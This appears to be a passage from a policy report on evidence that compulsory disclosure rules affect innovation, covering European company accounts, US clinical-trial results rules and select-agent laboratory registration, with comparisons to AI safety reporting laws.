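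The study's estimate for total research spending is also imprecise. Its margin of error runs from a fall of about 15 per cent to a rise of about 23 per cent for each additional 10 per cent of firms required to publish, so a moderate fall is possible.

### From small firms to large ones

Breuer and colleagues also estimated the effects separately by firm size. The last column of the table gives the change when another 10 per cent of firms in the industry must publish.

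| Employees | Average share innovating | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 50 | 32% | −1.4 |
| 50 to 249 | 46% | −0.8 |
| 250 or more | 63% | −0.3 |

Only the fall among small firms is clearly distinguishable from chance. Large firms' total spending rose by an estimated 37 per cent. A rise that big should have noticeably increased the industry totals, so the direction of this result is more believable than its size.

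Having to publish accounts can hurt a firm, but it can also benefit when other firms have to publish theirs. The researchers separated the two effects using data on how much industries buy from and sell to one another. Requiring another 10 per cent of an industry's own firms to publish lowered the share that innovate by 2.3 percentage points. The same increase among the firms the industry traded with raised the share by about 1.3 percentage points.

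Breuer and colleagues could not determine why innovation moved towards large firms. Small firms may suffer more from publication because they depend on a single niche, while large firms have the money to enter markets that look profitable. But the largest firms had to publish in every country, whatever its thresholds. A lower threshold forced more of their smaller competitors to publish while revealing nothing new about the largest firms, so the largest firms could gain from it even if publication harmed firms of every size equally.

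American evidence suggests that disclosure can harm listed companies too. They already had to file accounts in 1993, when the United States introduced EDGAR, an electronic database that made the filings much easier to read. Companies reduced their investment in innovation after joining the database, according to the University at Buffalo's *Stifling corporate innovation* (2024). Another study of EDGAR, which Breuer and colleagues cite, found that the total number of patents in an industry rose.

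### Germany's enforcement reform of 2007

Germany had the European rule in law for years but barely enforced it. Firms were supposed to file accounts with local courts, which did not check whether they had, and only 5 to 10 per cent complied. In 2007, under pressure from the EU, the government created a central electronic register and introduced escalating fines. Compliance rose above 90 per cent, and more than 900,000 firms' accounts became public for the first time.

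The reform did not apply to firms whose owners are personally liable for their debts. Breuer and colleagues could therefore use difference-in-differences to compare local markets, each one industry in one county, from 2002 to 2013. Markets with many limited-liability firms should have changed more after 2007 than those with few. For every additional 10 per cent of firms with limited liability, the share of firms that innovated fell by 1.3 points relative to other markets, from an average of 55 per cent.

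Total innovation spending also fell in these local markets. The fall was concentrated in markets with few firms, where some firms stopped innovating. If a competitor in another county expanded in response, the local figures would not include that growth, but the European comparison would, because it covers whole national industries. The German result is therefore good evidence that the requirement harmed the firms that had to publish, but weak evidence that German research fell as a whole.

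The financial crisis began at about the same time as the reform and could have hit limited-liability firms harder. The researchers controlled for yearly changes in each county and each industry. Also controlling for firms' ties to Commerzbank, a large bank that ran into trouble, hardly changed the results. Firms in markets more affected by the reform also reported fewer financing problems afterward, which is hard to explain by a shortage of credit.

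The reform also seems to have reduced the rewards for innovating. In the more affected markets, products new to the market made up a smaller share of sales, and process improvements cut costs less often. This is consistent with competitors taking some of the gains. If firms had spent less because they were avoiding duplicate work, these returns should have held steady or risen.

Patents fell in the German markets, but the European data showed no clear change in the total number of patents, and the direction of the estimated change depended on the statistical method. A firm that can no longer rely on secrecy may patent an invention it would have hidden, so patents can rise while innovation falls. Even the broader survey does not measure how valuable an innovation is. The study also cannot show whether society gained or lost overall, because it leaves out effects on other countries and most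 effects on other industries.

### Accounts and AI safety reports

Published accounts show competitors where a firm makes its money. American state laws require safety frameworks and model reports, but these do not have to include profit margins or research budgets. Anthropic's prospectus is much closer to the European accounts because it revealed how the company divided its computing spending between research and serving customers.

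A model report could instead reveal technical knowledge, such as test results that help competitors decide which research to copy, although developers may redact trade secrets. The EU AI Act's training summaries could expose valuable sources of data, but most are still too vague to do so. On present evidence, these AI documents probably harm innovators less than full accounts do.

Risk disclosure in the United States is a closer parallel in subject matter. In 2005 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, required listed companies to publish a section on the risks they face. Afterwards, the average firm spent $1.294 million less on research and development and obtained 0.371 fewer patents, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Does Mandatory Risk Disclosure Harm Corporate Innovation?* But those disclosures covered risks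 to the business and its investors, whereas AI frameworks mostly cover harm to the public. Because the rule applied nationwide, its effect is also hard to separate from everything else that affected listed companies in those years.

The shift towards large firms may not carry over to American state AI laws, which place their main publication duties on the largest developers. Smaller developers can read anything useful in the published frameworks without having to publish their own, whereas lower accounting thresholds exposed smaller firms to competitors that already had to publish. The EU AI Act is more likely to produce a shift towards large firms, because its documentation duties have no revenue threshold.

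Governments can also collect information without publishing it. Companies House, which keeps Britain's company register, announced in June 2026 that small companies must file profit and loss accounts from April 2028 but may keep them off the public register. In Hansard's *Written Statements* (2026), the minister cited commercial risks to smaller companies and possible effects on investment. Police and tax officials will still see the figures. American developers' summaries of the risks from internal use are also confidential. This protects developers from competitors but prevents customers and outside researchers from checking what the developers told the state.

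## Compulsory publication of clinical trial results

A company's clinical trial results can help its rivals plan their research more than its financial accounts can, because the results show whether a drug works. Since 2007, US law has required drug companies to register most trials of new drugs and publish many of the results, without changing the evidence needed for approval. Later studies found signs that companies then tested drugs more slowly and dropped more projects, but also started more trials of existing drugs.

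### What companies must publish

A new drug normally goes through three phases of trials. Phase 1 tests safety and dosage in 20 to 100 people. Phase 2 tests whether the drug seems to work in several hundred patients, and only a quarter to a third of drugs go on to Phase 3. Phase 3, with up to 3,000 patients, usually provides the evidence on which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) bases its approval decision.

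The FDA Amendments Act of 2007 required companies to register trials from Phase 2 onwards on a public website, ClinicalTrials.gov, within 21 days of enrolling the first patient. They also had to post a summary of results within a year of the trial's end, unless the drug never won approval, so they could keep many failures private. Enforcement was also weak, and only about 40 per cent of trials reported results within a year, according to Cunningham, Ederer and colleagues in *Disclosure and the Pace of Drug Development*.

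A regulation known as the Final Rule extended the duty. It took effect on 18 January 2017, and companies had to comply from 18 April, according to the government's summary, *FDAAA 801 and the Final Rule*. Another official summary, *Changes from Current Practice Described in the Final Rule* (2016), lists the main additions. Companies must now also publish results for unapproved drugs, together with the trial's full protocol, or detailed plan. The normal deadline is still one year, but companies can postpone publication in some circumstances.

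*Clinical Trials Registration and Results Information Submission* (eCFR, 2016) requires a company to report how many people started and finished the trial, the outcome on every measure it chose in advance, and tables of deaths and other harms. The company may redact trade secrets from the protocol. Phase 1 trials are exempt.

### When waiting pays

Cunningham and colleagues use a simple model to explain why publication might slow research. Two companies have similar drugs, and each can start a trial now or wait one period. A trial costs c and succeeds with probability p, and a successful drug is worth π. With probability ρ the two drugs succeed or fail together, and otherwise their results are independent. If one company starts first, the other sees the result with probability α, which rises when the law requires publication. Money earned a period later is worth only δ times as much.

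Suppose a successful drug is worth $100 million, a trial costs $30 million, p and ρ are both one half, and δ is 0.92. A company that starts now makes 0.5 × 100 − 30 = $20 million on average.

A company that waits may see its rival's result first. If the rival succeeded, the company's own chance of success rises to 75 per cent and its trial is worth $45 million. If the rival failed, the chance falls to 25 per cent. The trial would then lose $5 million on average, so the company skips it. Both results are equally likely, so seeing the result first makes the project worth $22.5 million instead of $20 million. Waiting is therefore worth, in millions of dollars,

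0.92 × (20 + 2.5α).

| Chance of seeing the rival's result | Value of starting now | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $20 million | $18.4 million |
| 50% | $20 million | $19.6 million |
| 68% | $20 million | $19.96 million |
| 78% | $20 million | $20.2 million |
| 100% | $20 million | $20.7 million |

Waiting becomes the better choice once α passes about 70 per cent. The values of 68 and 78 per cent are the shares of Phase 2 trials with published results before and after the 2017 rule. A change of that size would be just enough to make this company wait, since at 78 per cent it gains only about $0.2 million by waiting. The other numbers are invented.

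If both companies wait, neither benefits, because there is no result to read. A company whose rival waits therefore does better by starting. The model allows two outcomes: one company starts while the other waits for its result, or each chooses at random. In the example, companies choosing at random would each start at once with a probability of 89 per cent when α is 78 per cent. That probability falls to 70 per cent when publication is certain.

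Competition gives companies a second reason to wait. Suppose two unrelated drugs treat the same disease, and the market has room for only one. Each company would like to know whether its rival has failed before paying for its own trial, even though the rival's result wouldn't show whether its own drug works.

The example assumes that a success earns money only once, as in the last proof in the paper's appendix. In the main version of the model, an early success earns money in both periods. With those payoffs, and no competition between the drugs, waiting is never more profitable than starting early, contrary to the paper's first proposition. In the example, starting early would bring in another $46 million on average, far more than waiting for a rival's result could save. The argument for delay therefore holds only if an early success doesn't bring a large extra period of sales.

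### Slower trials after 2017

Cunningham and colleagues tested the prediction with commercial databases of company-sponsored trials from 2010 to 2019.

| | Before 2017 | From 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 2 results published within 24 months | 68% | 78% |
| The same, for successful trials | 85% | 92% |
| The same, for unsuccessful trials | 60% | 75% |
| Median length of a Phase 2 trial | About 700 days | About 900 days |
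| Phase 1 trials followed by another trial of the drug within a year | Nearly 70% | Below 50% |
| Active sites two years into a Phase 2 cancer trial | About 8 | Fewer than 4 |

The rule almost certainly caused much of the rise in publication. Before and after 2017, companies published at a similar rate for most of the first year after a trial ended. The difference appeared at the new one-year deadline, when many companies published the results of failed trials.

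The slowdown is harder to attribute to the rule, because the last three rows only compare one period with another, and trials may have become more complex or expensive for other reasons. The slowdown also began before the rule took effect at the start of 2017. Companies completed trials begun in 2016 at about 71 per cent of the rate for those begun in 2010, and trials begun in 2017 at 52 per cent. The rule could still have had an effect, because the government had announced it in 2014 and many trials begun in 2016 ended after it applied.

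Other explanations look less likely. The pattern remained when the economists excluded data from after March 2020, so the pandemic did not create it. Paperwork is probably not the main cause either. Among trials run by universities and other non-commercial sponsors, the share with results published within two years rose from about 20 to 60 per cent, yet these trials slowed little, if at all. The comparison is imperfect, though, because academic trials have different aims and funding.

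A company might also prolong a trial to protect its own secrets. Results are due one year after completion, so finishing later delays when rivals can read them. Longer trials alone don't show whether a company had this motive or was waiting to read somebody else's results.

### Do companies learn from each other's trials?

To find out whether companies respond to one another's results, Cunningham and colleagues looked at drugs that act on the body in the same way. An increase of one standard deviation in the number of successful Phase 2 trials of such drugs raised a drug's monthly chance of starting a Phase 2 trial by 1.65 percentage points. The same increase in unsuccessful trials lowered it by 1.17 points. Companies seem to treat a related drug's result as evidence about their own drug.

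For drugs that treat similar diseases, the effects were reversed. Rivals' successes lowered the chance of a new trial by 1.08 points, while their failures raised it by 1.86 points. This fits the competition part of the model, in which a rival's failure leaves more of the market open.

The directions of these effects are more believable than their sizes. The average monthly chance of starting a Phase 2 trial was about 1 per cent, so a fall of 1.17 percentage points would take it below zero. The economists also ran four versions with further controls, and in three of them at least one of the two effects for drugs that work in the same way lost statistical significance. The test covers the whole period, so it can show that companies learn from results but not that the 2017 rule made them wait.

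A second, more direct test of waiting counted, for each Phase 2 cancer trial, the related finished trials with unpublished results. If companies wait for results, they should hold back more when more results are pending, especially once the law makes publication likely. Before 2017, the number of pending results made no clear difference. From 2017, a doubling of that number was associated with a monthly chance of completion about 0.4 percentage points lower, compared with an average of 1.8 per cent, and about 0.35 fewer active sites per trial, compared with an average of 3.8.

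This is the best evidence that the rule itself caused delay, because there is no obvious reason an industry-wide rise in costs would have the largest effect where many results were pending. The link mostly held when the economists controlled for the number of related trials that had started or finished, which matters because a crowded field might also have slowed trials by making patients harder to recruit. The link explains only part of the fall in sites, and the evidence comes only from cancer research.

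### Suspended projects after the 2007 law

The earlier law seems to have affected whether companies continued their projects. In *Information Disclosure and Peer Innovation*, Hsu, Lee and colleagues (2024) followed 6,537 drug projects at 1,056 companies from 2002 to 2012. They counted a project as suspended if the company announced it or gave no update for an unusually long time. On average, companies suspended 11 per cent of projects a year. After the law, the yearly chance of suspension was 4.7 percentage points higher, allowing for differences between companies, diseases and projects.

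That figure is another before-and-after comparison, and it spans the financial crisis, so Hsu and colleagues also used difference-in-differences. Leading medical journals had announced in 2004 that they would require researchers to register trials before submitting papers about them. Companies should therefore already have had more information about diseases where universities ran many trials, and the 2007 law should have mattered most for diseases where companies ran nearly all the trials.

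The results were consistent with this. In diseases where the share of company-sponsored projects was 20 percentage points higher, the suspension rate rose by an extra half a percentage point after the law, or 4.9 per cent of its average. The number of new projects in these diseases fell by 6.5 per cent relative to other diseases. These effects are far smaller than the simple comparison suggests, but they are differences between more and less exposed diseases, so they don't measure the law's total effect.

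Hsu and colleagues attribute the change to learning from failure. Before the law, a company was less likely to suspend a project after rivals had suspended theirs in the same disease and phase, as one would expect if it hoped to take their market share. After the law, rivals' suspensions discouraged companies more from continuing their own projects. The shift was strongest among companies with few recent successes, and when the rivals that suspended projects had good records. Companies short of money also reacted more strongly, perhaps because they could least afford a trial likely to fail.

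This explanation has two problems. The 2007 law did not require results for drugs that never won approval, so it left out many of the failures companies were supposed to learn from, though registered trial designs and voluntary reports could have filled some of the gap. The comparison between diseases also assumes that academic trials were already fairly open, but in Cunningham and colleagues' data only about a fifth of non-commercial Phase 2 trials had published results within two years, even between 2010 and 2016. The law may well have increased suspensions, but it is less clear that detailed reports of failures were the reason.

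### More trials of existing drugs

The 2017 expansion also seems to have encouraged some research. Wang's *Learning from Failure* found a significant increase in new trials. The increase became visible a year after the change and persisted, and it came from trials of existing drugs, not novel ones. Wang calls this a "fast-follow" strategy, in which companies use others' published results to move quickly with something already known.

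Trials can slow down even as their total number rises. Suppose companies ran 1,000 Phase 1 trials of new drugs and followed 700 of them with another trial within a year, while also running 1,000 trials of existing drugs. If the follow-up trials fell to 500 and the trials of existing drugs rose to 1,300, the combined total would rise from 1,700 to 1,800. Cunningham and colleagues' follow-up figure covers only drugs that had not been approved at the time of the Phase 1 trial, so it could fall even as companies found new uses for older drugs. After a failed trial is published, one company can decide to wait while another learns where an existing drug might do better.

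The 2007 and 2017 results are harder to reconcile, since Hsu and colleagues found fewer new projects and Wang found more new trials. They counted different things, because one drug project can include several trials. Also, only the later rule required results for unapproved drugs. Both studies describe companies learning from failures, but that alone doesn't explain why the total fell in one case and rose in the other. Counting new and existing drugs separately, in the same database and under both rules, would show whether the results conflict.

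The mix of trials may matter more for innovation than the total number. A trial of an existing drug can help patients, and the drug's safety is usually better understood from the start. But if such trials replace tests of new compounds, the number of trials could rise while companies explore fewer new ideas. This shift toward imitation would not appear as a fall in research spending or activity.

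### When stopping early is a gain

Most drugs that enter Phase 2 fail, so a company that suspends a project early often saves money and spares patients a treatment that doesn't work. Hsu and colleagues found that companies' investment followed their opportunities more closely after the 2007 law. Drugs whose development began after the law also had about half as many reports of serious side effects each year. This difference may overstate the law's benefit, because drugs that started development after 2007 and reached the market by 2017 were developed quickly and may not be typical.

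Companies will also abandon some drugs that would have worked. In the numerical example, a company that skips its trial after a rival's failure avoids an average loss of $5 million, but one in four of those trials would have succeeded. The company ignores what patients would have gained from the drug beyond what they paid for it. By Cunningham and colleagues' formula, full publication does more harm than good in the example if that extra benefit exceeds about $4.5 million per successful drug, which is small compared with the $100 million the drug is worth to its maker.

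Their formula leaves out the value of published results to doctors, patients and other researchers, although informing them was a main purpose of the rules. It also leaves out the benefit to people who were spared a hopeless trial. Hsu and colleagues tried to compare the gains and losses using World Health Organization data on 20 leading causes of ill health. Between 2000 and 2016, the burden of disease rose by 4 per cent for the causes where growth in drug projects had slowed most, and fell by 8 per cent for the others. This is weak evidence of harm, because the comparison covers few diseases and many other things affect health. Hsu and colleagues did not reach a conclusion about the overall effect on welfare.

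### What AI developers could learn by waiting

AI developers probably learn much less from the reports their rivals must publish than drug companies do. A Phase 2 report gives the results of an expensive experiment, even if it failed. An AI developer that spent months on a training method that didn't work doesn't have to reveal this in either the American release reports or the EU's public training summaries.

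AI developers also have less time to wait than drug companies. In the drug example, seeing a rival's result raises the value of a project by at most 12.5 per cent, so a company that loses more than about 11 per cent by arriving one period late should start at once. An AI developer whose customers switch to the best available model could lose more than that in a few months. A large developer may also have ordered its computing capacity more than a year in advance, and would have to find another use for that capacity while it waited. Drug companies work more slowly, and Hsu and colleagues note that the FDA typically gives a newly approved drug at least five years of exclusive rights, while a newly released AI model gets no similar protection.

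Imitation seems more plausible than waiting, especially among developers behind the leaders, if a report reveals more than they could learn by using the released model.

A different AI rule could come closer to the drug rules by requiring developers to publish the results of every very large training run within a year, including the failures. A smaller company might then postpone a run costing hundreds of millions of dollars until it saw whether a rival's similar run worked. A rule that covered only failed safety methods would give developers less reason to delay their products, and it could save them from repeating each other's mistakes.

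## Registration of laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens

An American laboratory needs a federal certificate to hold any of several dozen pathogens and toxins known as select agents. The rules don't limit how much research a laboratory does with these agents, and its duties rarely depend on what it discovers. After Congress tightened the rules in 2001 and 2002, research on two of the listed pathogens grew quickly, but each published paper cost several times as much as before.

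### What laboratories must do

*Pathogen Security* (Morse, 2015) traces the rules to 1995, when a man with links to a white supremacist group ordered plague bacteria from an American supplier. No law stopped him from owning them. A 1996 law then required anyone who shipped or received a listed agent to register. After the anthrax letters of 2001, the FBI asked for a list of laboratories that held anthrax bacteria. The list was probably incomplete, because a laboratory that had not sent or received any since April 1997 had not had to register.

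Two more laws closed this gap. The USA PATRIOT Act of October 2001 barred some people, including fugitives and anyone convicted of a serious crime, from possessing select agents. The Bioterrorism Preparedness Act of 2002 extended the registration requirement from transfers to possession and use. A laboratory must now submit the names and fingerprints of everyone who needs access, so that the government can check them. It must also keep an inventory, get approval for transfers and admit inspectors.

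The law calls this registration, but it works as a licence because holding an agent without a certificate is illegal. NIAID, the US federal institute that funds most civilian research on infectious disease, reinforces the requirement by telling grant holders to complete registration before they spend its money on select agents.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on governing AI systems that companies use internally, examines the registration rules for laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens because they apply long before a product reaches the market. China's registration of AI services, by contrast, is a condition of public release. A pathogen laboratory has the same duties whether or not it publishes its results, and a breakthrough doesn't normally add to them.

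The rules depart from neutrality in one respect, by requiring advance approval for a few kinds of experiment because of what they might produce. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reports penalties of $40,000 to $1 million in two cases where laboratories broke this requirement. Laboratories also have extra security duties if they hold any of the thirteen agents that the government considers most dangerous if misused. Those duties depend on what a laboratory holds, much as duties under the American AI laws depend on training compute.

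Brickley reported in *Sweeping controls on select agents* that officials expected the 2002 changes to affect more than 1,500 institutions and cost each between $23,400 and $730,400 in the first year. Ten years later, Morse counted just over 400 registered facilities. Some institutions gave up their collections instead of registering, but the original estimate may also have been too high, so the difference between the two figures isn't a measure of how many left the field.

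Part of the cost of compliance is fixed, because a laboratory has to install and maintain locks and alarms however many experiments it runs. But each additional researcher needs a clearance and each additional sample needs a record, so the rules also raise the marginal cost of research.

### Papers per million dollars

Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010), in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act*, looked for signs of harm in the publication record. They counted papers on the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus, both select agents, and on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium the rules don't cover. They divided the number of papers on each by the federal research money awarded for it. The cost columns in the table are derived from their figures.

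| | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Cost per paper before | Cost per paper after | Cost multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | $59,000 | $333,000 | 5.7 |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | $71,000 | $167,000 | 2.3 |
| *Klebsiella* | 26 | 17 | $38,000 | $59,000 | 1.5 |

Research on *Klebsiella* also became more expensive, although the laws did not apply to it. If the same general rise affected all three organisms, the part specific to select agents is

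anthrax: (17/3) ÷ (26/17) = 3.7

Ebola: (14/6) ÷ (26/17) = 1.5.

Dias and colleagues summarised their result as a two- to fivefold increase in cost, without subtracting the rise in cost for *Klebsiella*. Some press reports made the contrast look even sharper. Discover's *Study: Patriot Act Made Anthrax Research 5-6x More Expensive*, for example, repeated a statement that the comparison figures had stayed the same. CIDRAP's *NEWS SCAN* (2010) correctly reported that the comparison figure fell from 26 to 17.

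The anthrax figure is also sensitive to rounding. A published value of 3 could be anything from 2.5 to 3.5, so the relative increase could be anywhere from 3.2 to 4.4 because of rounding alone.

### Money, buildings and a different kind of research

The anthrax letters prompted both the stricter rules and a surge of funding. According to Miller's *Bioterrorism Research*, the federal government released billions of dollars for bioterrorism research, an unprecedented amount. The rules didn't cover *Klebsiella* research, but it also received little of the new funding, so comparing it with anthrax research measures the combined effect of the rules and the funding.

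A large enough surge in funding can make papers more expensive without any new rule. California Healthline's *Scientists Send Petition to NIH Over Concerns About Shift in Funds* describes a complaint by 758 scientists that federal money for research on bacteria such as anthrax had increased fifteenfold since 2001. If the number of papers grows with the square root of funding, as earnings did in the worked example of a developer, fifteen times the money would produce only 3.9 times as many papers, and each paper would cost 3.9 times as much. That is slightly more than the whole relative increase for anthrax. The square root is an assumption, so this doesn't show that the rules added no cost, only that diminishing returns could produce an increase this large.

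The petitioners also complained that grants for work on bacteria that cause diseases such as tuberculosis and syphilis had fallen by 27 to 41 per cent. They had a stake in the argument, but the comparison is less reliable if *Klebsiella* grants also fell. A field that loses funding may keep its most productive projects, which would hold down its cost per paper.

Papers also appear years after the money that pays for them. Suppose a field receives $10 million a year and publishes 170 papers, or 17 per million dollars. If funding jumps to $50 million but new projects take three years to publish, the field still produces 170 papers a year for those three years. That is 3.4 per million, a fall almost exactly as large as the one seen for anthrax. Output then rises to 850 papers a year, which is again 17 per million. The average over the first six years of higher funding is 10.2, so a delay of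 this length would explain only part of a lasting fall.

Constructing new buildings lengthens the delay between funding and publication. Brickley's *Vying for biodefense dollars* reported that three universities were competing for $275 million in federal grants to build one or two high-security laboratories. If the funding totals include construction money, it would lower the number of papers per dollar well before the laboratories opened.

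The research itself also changed. *Competing Responsibilities*, a report by the American science and university associations AAAS, AAU and APLU, notes that the new money supported vaccine and drug development as well as basic research. A vaccine project can be expensive and successful while producing few papers. Morse, who helped design the registration scheme and worked at the agency that ran it, objects that Dias and colleagues did not allow for such changes or for the rising cost of animal studies. He adds that universities were charging more of their researchers' salaries to grants. The salary trend presumably affected *Klebsiella* research too, so the comparison already accounts for at least some of its effect.

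Another reason for caution is that the relative increase was 3.7 times for anthrax but only 1.5 times for Ebola, although the same laws applied to both pathogens. Ebola research already took place in a few heavily secured laboratories, so the new rules may have added less there. A larger surge of funding for anthrax could also explain the difference.

Dias and colleagues acknowledged that their data were soft and that they could not match grants to particular papers. The surge, the delay and the move towards product development would all have raised the cost per paper, so 3.7 and 1.5 are probably too high as estimates of the rules' effect, though it is impossible to tell from these data by how much.

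### More researchers and different partners

Dias and colleagues found that more papers on both regulated pathogens appeared each year after 2002, despite the higher cost, and that they came from more authors and organisations. Research spread out, although they had expected it to become concentrated in a few institutions that controlled access to the agents.

New authors entered the field faster, even allowing for funding, but many did not stay. *Klebsiella* research had neither the influx nor the higher turnover. The paperwork may have driven some newcomers away. Morse's more ordinary explanation is that many were graduate students who moved on after finishing their degrees, and a field that expands quickly will have many graduate students.

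Changes in international collaboration are hard to explain by the rules alone. Papers written jointly by American and foreign scientists increased for Ebola. They decreased for anthrax, but only in research that did not require possession of live, virulent bacteria, where the registration duties should have mattered least. Grant reports in *Biosecurity laws hobble research* that American laboratories working on either pathogen were collaborating less with foreign ones, but the published data don't support that for Ebola.

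Counting joint papers can miss how much harder each one has become to produce. Researchers told Dias and colleagues that they had kept their partners but that collaboration was slower, particularly when samples had to cross a border. Lisa Hensley, a virologist at a US Army institute, told Grant that she had waited nine months for a virus sample from Germany. By then other countries had adopted strict laws too and the Army had added its own rules, so the American legislation was only one possible cause of the wait.

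### Evidence on the compliance burden

In a survey from 2004 and 2005 that Morse cites, about 40 per cent of select agent researchers said they had paid for required security upgrades out of research funds. This is an example of the wealth channel, since a laboratory with a fixed grant then has less left for experiments. More than 20 per cent said the rules were affecting their ability to collaborate. Even so, 93.4 per cent of respondents to a later survey agreed that the government should regulate these agents.

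Waiting is a large part of the burden. *The Impact of Regulations, Safety Considerations and Physical Limitations on Research Progress* (Shurtleff, Garza and colleagues, 2012) reports that health screening takes one to two months and a background investigation 3 to 24 months at laboratories with the highest level of containment. The longest investigations are for top secret clearances, which many institutions don't require. Refusals are rare. The Federal Select Agent Program had 8,902 people with active clearances in 2024 and denied access to 18.

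Even a short delay can matter to someone on a two-year contract. FTAC (2015), a federal advisory group, recommended letting people who already had access at one institution move to another without waiting for a new assessment. That would reduce delays without giving access to anyone the government had not checked.

Berger, DiEuliis and colleagues (2018), in *Historical Case Studies for the Opportunity Cost Analysis*, interviewed people in universities, public laboratories and industry. Some institutions had stopped supporting select agent research because of the cost of security and growing administrative work. Others had limited the number of staff with access and cut back visits by outside scientists. Some researchers had switched to work that the rules did not cover. These interviews are useful evidence of how the rules can redirect research, but they covered a limited number of people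 and were not designed to measure how common these responses were.

The number of people with clearance has fallen by about a third from the 13,171 whom Morse reports for the end of 2012. Institutions may have limited access to save money, but the decline could also reflect reduced biodefence funding or laboratories moving on to other diseases. The totals don't show which of these explanations is correct.

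*Laboratory Safety and Research Productivity* (Galasso, Luo and Zhu, 2023) offers a cleaner comparison, using 592 chemistry laboratories at the University of California. The university introduced more inspections, more training and stricter protocols after a research assistant died following a fire in 2008. In a difference-in-differences comparison, laboratories that handled chemicals or biological substances published about 3 per cent fewer papers a year relative to those that did only theory or computing, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

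That result is more convincing evidence of how rules affect output than the anthrax figures, because it isn't complicated by a surge of money for one group. But the chemists did not need a certificate or a background check, so their burden was probably lighter. The laboratories that had used dangerous compounds most heavily also cut back on flammable and unfamiliar ones. Output can therefore hold steady while researchers change what they work with.

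### Growth that hides a cost

The worked example of a developer shows how funding can conceal the effect of a rule. The developer earned 40√x from x units of research and chose x = 400. Suppose demand for AI doubles its earnings to 80√x at the same time as a documentation duty adds 0.1 to the cost of each unit. The developer now chooses about 1,322 units, but without the duty it would have chosen 1,600. The duty therefore reduces its research by 17 per cent, even though its research has more than tripled.

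AI investment has surged as the first reporting and registration laws have taken effect, so rising numbers of models, papers or researchers cannot show that those laws are harmless. The cost of each result is more informative, provided the comparison covers developers whose funding grew at a similar rate. A regulator could ask companies how many staff hours each model report or audit took, how many days of delay it caused, and how both figures changed over time. The government collected no such baseline for select agents before 2002, and sixteen years later Berger and colleagues still found little or no quantitative data on the rules' indirect effects.
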